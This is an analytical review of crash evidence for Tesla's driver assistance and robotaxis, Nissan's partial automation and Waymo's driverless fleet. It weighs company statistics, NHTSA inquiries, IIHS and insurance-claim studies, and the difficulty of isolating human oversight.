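In the first column, cars with Nissan's system had about a quarter fewer of these crashes, but something else about the cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference. It was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system and its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. The gap in lane departures was also wider in the dark, so better headlights may have helped.

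Drivers may not have used the system enough to produce the motorway result. In an earlier field test that Cicchino cites, Volvo drivers had Pilot Assist on for an average of 8% to 20% of their miles on motorways. If crashes are spread evenly over those miles, a perfect system that is on for 20% of the miles could prevent at most 20% of crashes. The Nissan estimates are higher, at 25% and 26%, although their intervals also include smaller effects.

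Emergency braking and collision warnings had a much clearer effect. On motorways, Rogues with these features but no driving automation hit the vehicle ahead about half as often as Rogues without them (ratio 0.51, interval 0.36–0.71).

The study doesn't rule out a benefit from partial automation, because the systems were early designs, the crash numbers were small, and Cicchino didn't know when drivers had them on. She also couldn't split the mileage by road type. If owners of equipped cars do a larger share of their driving on motorways, the study would underestimate the system's benefit there. Her conclusion, that partial automation is a convenience feature until strong evidence shows otherwise, seems fair. The possible benefit is limited, since only 6% of police-reported US crashes in 2021 were of these types and happened on interstates.

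### Tesla's own figures

Tesla publishes much more favourable numbers. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), cars using Full Self-Driving in North America travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions, which Tesla defines as crashes that deploy an airbag. Tesla estimates that the average US car travels about 699,000 miles between such collisions.

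That is a seven- or eightfold difference, but it compares new Teslas with cars of every age and condition. Teslas driven manually with active safety features went about 2.1 million miles between major collisions. Compared with those cars, Full Self-Driving's advantage falls to between 2.4 and 2.7 times. In Europe, Tesla reports 4.1 times fewer collisions with Full Self-Driving than in its manually driven cars, over more than 100 million kilometres in five countries.

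The comparison within Tesla's fleet is better, but drivers still choose when to turn the system on. Suppose 80% of assisted miles and 20% of manual miles were on interstates, where crashes per mile were a third as frequent as on other roads. Assisted driving would then have 46% fewer crashes per mile even if the system had no effect. These shares are made up, and Full Self-Driving also works in cities, but the example shows how much the choice of roads could matter. Cicchino reports that when Goodall adjusted Tesla's earlier Autopilot figures for the amount of freeway driving, the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer together than Tesla had reported.

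Drivers also tend to take over when something is going wrong. In the recordings Wang and Zhou analysed, time to collision usually kept falling after a takeover in a closing conflict. A comparison that counts a crash a few seconds after a takeover as manual would therefore make the automation look safer than it is. Independent researchers would need Tesla's trip-level data to check both effects.

Even a perfect comparison of this kind would measure a Tesla with a supervising driver. It wouldn't show how the software drives alone.

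### The traffic-law inquiry

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving breaks traffic laws, for example by running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA's opening document covers about 2.88 million Teslas and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light and collided with other vehicles, according to TribLive.

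By December NHTSA knew of at least 80 violations, 62 of them from owners' complaints, according to 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla’s FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*. That month it asked Tesla how the software detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but the agency extended the deadline for some of them to 23 February.

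The inquiry started as a preliminary evaluation, the first step before the agency could seek a recall, and it still seems to be at that stage. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* described it in October 2026 without reporting any upgrade, whereas the separate inquiry into poor visibility had moved to an engineering analysis in March.

About a quarter of the 58 incidents ended in a crash, but that figure doesn't measure how often drivers missed errors. Owners are much more likely to report a crash than a red light they noticed in time, and some who ran a light without consequences may not have realised it. The incidents do show that Full Self-Driving can make errors that a supervising driver has to catch within a second or two.

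### Fatal crashes in redacted filings

Tesla's reports to NHTSA can show that a driver-assistance system was on shortly before a fatal crash, but seldom much more. The news site Electrek has been matching these reports with police accounts and local news. Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported its latest matches in mid-November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Tesla listed a system as engaged in each of the following 2026 crashes.

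| Date and place | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May, Naples, Florida | Before dawn, a Model 3 hit an overturned lorry on a motorway and a man who had stopped to help | 3 |
| 22 August, Vineland, New Jersey | A Model Y crossed the central reservation and hit an oncoming SUV | 1 |
| 12 September, El Dorado Hills, California | A Model Y left the road, hit a tree and caught fire | 3 |

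A system counts as "engaged" if it was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. At 71 mph (114 km/h), the speed in the Naples filing, a car travels about 950 metres in that time. UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash* notes that the Vineland driver may have taken over before the car left the road.

A driving system may also be engaged without being in control. In another fatal crash, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's home in Texas. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

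The withheld parts of the filings would help answer such questions. Tesla treats the crash description, the software version and whether the road was within the system's operating limits as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Naples car was using Autopilot or the more capable Full Self-Driving. Playtech's *Șase decese în două accidente Tesla din SUA* adds that the authorities first stressed how hard the overturned, poorly lit lorry was to see, so an attentive driver might have hit it too.

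The remaining fields explain little about two fatal crashes from October 2025. In Arizona and Florida, Teslas stopped in a freeway lane with a driver-assistance system engaged, other vehicles hit them, and the Tesla drivers died. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* offers two explanations. The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or the car may have stopped because the driver had fallen asleep or become ill and wasn't responding. In the second case, the monitoring would have worked as designed but left the car in the path of fast traffic.

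Tesla has filed 4,669 crash reports since 2019, 69 of them marked as fatal, according to an Electrek count cited in UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*. The 264 reports in September 2026 were a monthly record. Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month* puts Tesla's share of all such reports at 85% in May and notes that the company had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its own. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives.

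These counts aren't enough to establish whether Teslas are more or less dangerous than other Level 2 cars, or whether their safety is changing. Tesla's fleet drives many more assisted miles than its rivals' and keeps growing, but Tesla publishes no mileage that outsiders can audit. NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla reports crashes. The Naples crash, for instance, appeared among the September filings, more than three months after it happened.

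### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The best evidence on driverless cars concerns Waymo. The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and sorts crashes into 11 types. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the main results.

| Crashes | Reduction against the human benchmark |
|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or worse | 85% |
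| At junctions | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 92% |
| With cyclists and motorcyclists | 82% |

Kusano and colleagues added an estimate of unreported crashes to the police figures for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider the adjustment reasonable, but it assumes that the crashes people don't report to the police resemble the minor contacts that Waymo has to report.

Waymo's latest release extends its own analysis to over 270 million miles in five urban areas through June 2026. Waymo reports 841 (82%) fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers. If chance were the only source of uncertainty, the true reduction in injury crashes would probably be between 79% and 85%.

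The result for serious injuries is less precise because so few crashes caused them. In Waymo's figures to March 2026, covering about 221 million miles, the reduction was 94%, or 47 fewer crashes, which implies about 50 expected and 3 observed. Allowing only for chance, a count of 3 is consistent with a true reduction between 82% and 99%.

Figures for one city can be much weaker evidence. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that it had no serious or fatal crashes over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where an average driver would have had about 1.2. But an average driver would also have had none over that distance about 30% of the time. Waymo's reductions there in airbag deployments (94%) and all injuries (86%) are more informative because both are statistically significant.

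None of these intervals accounts for error from a poor benchmark. One problem is that many robotaxis are empty, so nobody inside can be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52% of driverless cars that crashed had no passengers. Among the more severe crashes involving driverless cars between 2021 and 2024, someone was injured in 28% overall, but in 44% of those where the car was occupied.

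If giving every Waymo car a passenger raised its injury crashes in the same proportion, by 56%, the 82% reduction would shrink to about 72%. This rough correction could be too large or too small, because occupied and empty cars also drive different routes at different times, but it seems unlikely to remove the whole advantage.

### An independent check

IIHS did its own comparison for 2021 to 2024, using federal crash reports and police data. Teoh and colleagues first merged duplicate reports, reducing 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then excluded events off public roads, events that weren't crashes and cars under manual control, leaving 736.

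To compare these crashes fairly with those of human drivers, three researchers read every narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the vehicle's expensive sensors and company name. At least two had to agree, and all three discussed any remaining cases. They judged only 22% of the crashes reportable or possibly reportable.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, according to Smart Cities Dive, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. If we treat the human rate as exact and allow only for chance variation in Waymo's crash count, the reduction is between roughly 60% and 76%.

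The coding is subjective, but a few borderline cases wouldn't change the conclusion. Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, over three times the number counted.

Deciding which human drivers to compare the cars with is harder. IIHS excluded interstates and freeways, where driverless Waymos didn't operate at the time, but couldn't match the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage in that detail. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and very inexperienced drivers. Beating that average shows that replacing average driving would help, but not that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive adult.

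Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is more sceptical of the result and points out that crash data are much harder to sort through for automated vehicles than for human drivers. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. IIHS found no fatal crashes in the federal reports from its study period, but at the 2022 death rate, average drivers would have had about an even chance of going 50 million miles without one.

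### Insurance claims

People have a financial reason to file insurance claims, so claims data avoid some of the problems with police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper, summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among human drivers in general.

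Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. The drivers of those newer cars must have had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the general population. Newer vehicles therefore explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

These are liability claims, which mostly reflect damage that the insured vehicle caused. They largely miss crashes in which a robotaxi brakes strangely and gets hit from behind, if the other car's insurer pays. The study also isn't fully independent, since Waymo worked on it with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

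### Tesla's robotaxis and the Chinese fleets

Tesla's robotaxi record doesn't yet support a reliable crash rate, with or without safety monitors on board. The Dawn Project (2026), a group that campaigns against Full Self-Driving, claims that the Austin robotaxis have crashed at about four times the rate of the average human driver, even with trained monitors in the cars. It bases this on Tesla's own incident data.

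The claim could be right, but it depends heavily on which crashes are counted for automated vehicles and for human drivers. In the IIHS sample, only 22% of reported incidents were serious enough for a human driver to report. Comparing every incident in that sample with police-reported human crashes would have made the fleets look about 4.5 times worse than they were. The error should be smaller for Tesla, because its service opened in June 2025, the month NHTSA raised the reporting thresholds.

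Tesla doesn't disclose how many robotaxis it operates, and NHTSA's figure of about 1,000 is an estimate. To compare operation with and without monitors, outsiders would need the crashes and miles for each, by date and area. Even then, they would need to match the two groups carefully, because Tesla presumably removed monitors first where the cars were doing well.

Chinese companies also run large driverless fleets, but they don't appear to publish the crash and mileage records needed for a comparison like the IIHS one. Without those records, low accident numbers from a Chinese operator are no easier to interpret than high ones from Tesla.

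### Light, turning and type of crash

The best-known study of how results vary with conditions, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), matched 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. According to Jang's summary, the automated vehicles did better in most matched conditions, but they crashed 5.25 times as often as human-driven ones at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as often when turning.

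Those numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The data mix driverless systems with Level 2 cars, so they can't show whether the software or the supervising driver did worse at dusk. They also don't include mileage. If human drivers had 4 crashes per million miles at any hour, and an automated fleet had 1 by day and 2 at dusk, dusk would stand out in a sample of the fleet's crashes even though the fleet would still crash half as often per mile as human drivers at that hour.

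Jang's newer comparison covers every company that reports driverless crashes. It also lacks mileage data, so it compares the types of crashes, not how often they happen. The share of driverless crashes that involved a turn across another vehicle's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56.

The turning result doesn't directly contradict Abdel-Aty and Ding, because Jang looks at one type of turning crash and excludes cars with a driver on board. These crashes are a smaller share of a smaller total, so their rate is much lower. If Jang's ratios applied to Waymo's overall crash rate in the IIHS study, Waymo's cars would crash while turning across another vehicle's path 85% to 93% less often than people do. This estimate is rough, but it is consistent with the 96% reduction in crashes at junctions that Kusano and colleagues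 found.

Jang used a language model to sort the crash narratives, and its crash types matched the coded federal data 74% of the time. Its errors on single-vehicle crashes tended to weaken the finding. The federal data contain no direct check for turns, so that result is less certain.

In sideswipes and junction crashes, but not in rear-end crashes, driverless cars were also far more often standing still at impact than human-driven cars were.

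| Type of crash | Driverless cars stationary at impact | Human-driven cars stationary at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Sideswipe, same direction | 65% | 6% |
| Turning into another vehicle's path | 42% | 5% |
| Crossing paths at a junction | 20% | 0.4% |
| Rear-end | 52% | 65% |

This could mean that the cars stop for danger and the other driver hits them anyway, or that they stop where nobody expects it. The rear-end figures are somewhat reassuring. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers, and they hit the car ahead 91% less often. If abrupt braking were causing many crashes, Waymo's cars would probably have been hit from behind more often than human drivers.

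### Weather, roads and cities

Some evidence shows how results differ by city. Collision Repair Mag reports that in the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin.

The Austin figure means very little, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the average human rate for the four cities, human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so one more crash would change the result by around half.

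San Francisco's lower figure could have several explanations. The city's streets are dense and hilly, and human drivers there may already be slower and more careful. Waymo might find the city harder, or the police might record fewer minor crashes by human drivers there, which would make human drivers look safer. The published comparison can't separate these explanations, so the lower figure isn't good evidence about traffic density.

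Crash records are even thinner on weather and light. Comparing crash rates on rainy nights requires crash counts and miles driven in those conditions, for both automated vehicles and human drivers. NHTSA's inquiry into Full Self-Driving in poor visibility includes crashes but not the miles driven in poor visibility. In Cicchino's study, Nissans with partial automation left their lane 43% less often in the dark than those with lane departure prevention alone (ratio 0.57, interval 0.35–0.94), but differences in headlights may explain the gap.

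Speed mainly affects how severe the reported crashes are. Teoh and colleagues judged 18% of driverless incidents on roads with limits up to 25 mph (40 km/h) to be reportable, compared with 44% on roads with limits above 45 mph (72 km/h). Results from city streets therefore shouldn't be applied to motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars weren't yet operating.

These rates carry over even less well to unstructured traffic. Phoenix and San Francisco have marked lanes and mostly cars, while on the Chennai road seven in ten vehicles were two-wheelers. The human benchmark would also differ, because drivers in Chennai crash at different rates and for different reasons. To compare its cars with local drivers, a company would need reliable crash and mileage data from Chennai, but police records may miss many minor collisions with scooters.

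### Whether any record isolates human oversight

No public dataset separates the human's contribution from the software's. Tesla's figures combine the two. Waymo's figures come from cars without a driver, but remote staff sometimes help the cars, and the company doesn't publish how often.

A crash rate alone can't show how safe an automated system would be without its driver. In the example that introduced the missed-error model, both systems left the same number of errors uncaught per mile, so their crash records might look identical. Without the drivers, though, the less reliable system would be ten times as dangerous as the other.

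Waymo comes closest to having the data needed to compare crash rates with and without an operator, since it runs similar cars both ways. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 25 reportable crashes under supervision and 64 without a driver. But Waymo publishes mileage only for the driverless cars, so outsiders can't compare the two rates. Waymo also tends to use operators in new places and with new software, where errors are more likely, which could skew the comparison.

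Chen and Shladover (2024) compared supervised automated cars, driverless Waymo and Cruise cars, and Uber drivers, all in San Francisco. Using one city makes the comparison fairer, but the fleets still differed in software and routes, so a difference in their crash records wouldn't measure the operators' contribution.

A company could measure the effect of human oversight much better by running the same software version on the same routes with operators in only some of the cars, once it considered the cars safe enough to run without them. If a system isn't ready for that, the company could combine simulated replays of interventions with a record of the errors that operators missed. For private Level 2 cars, it would need similar records of errors, interventions and assisted miles, along with video of the driver.
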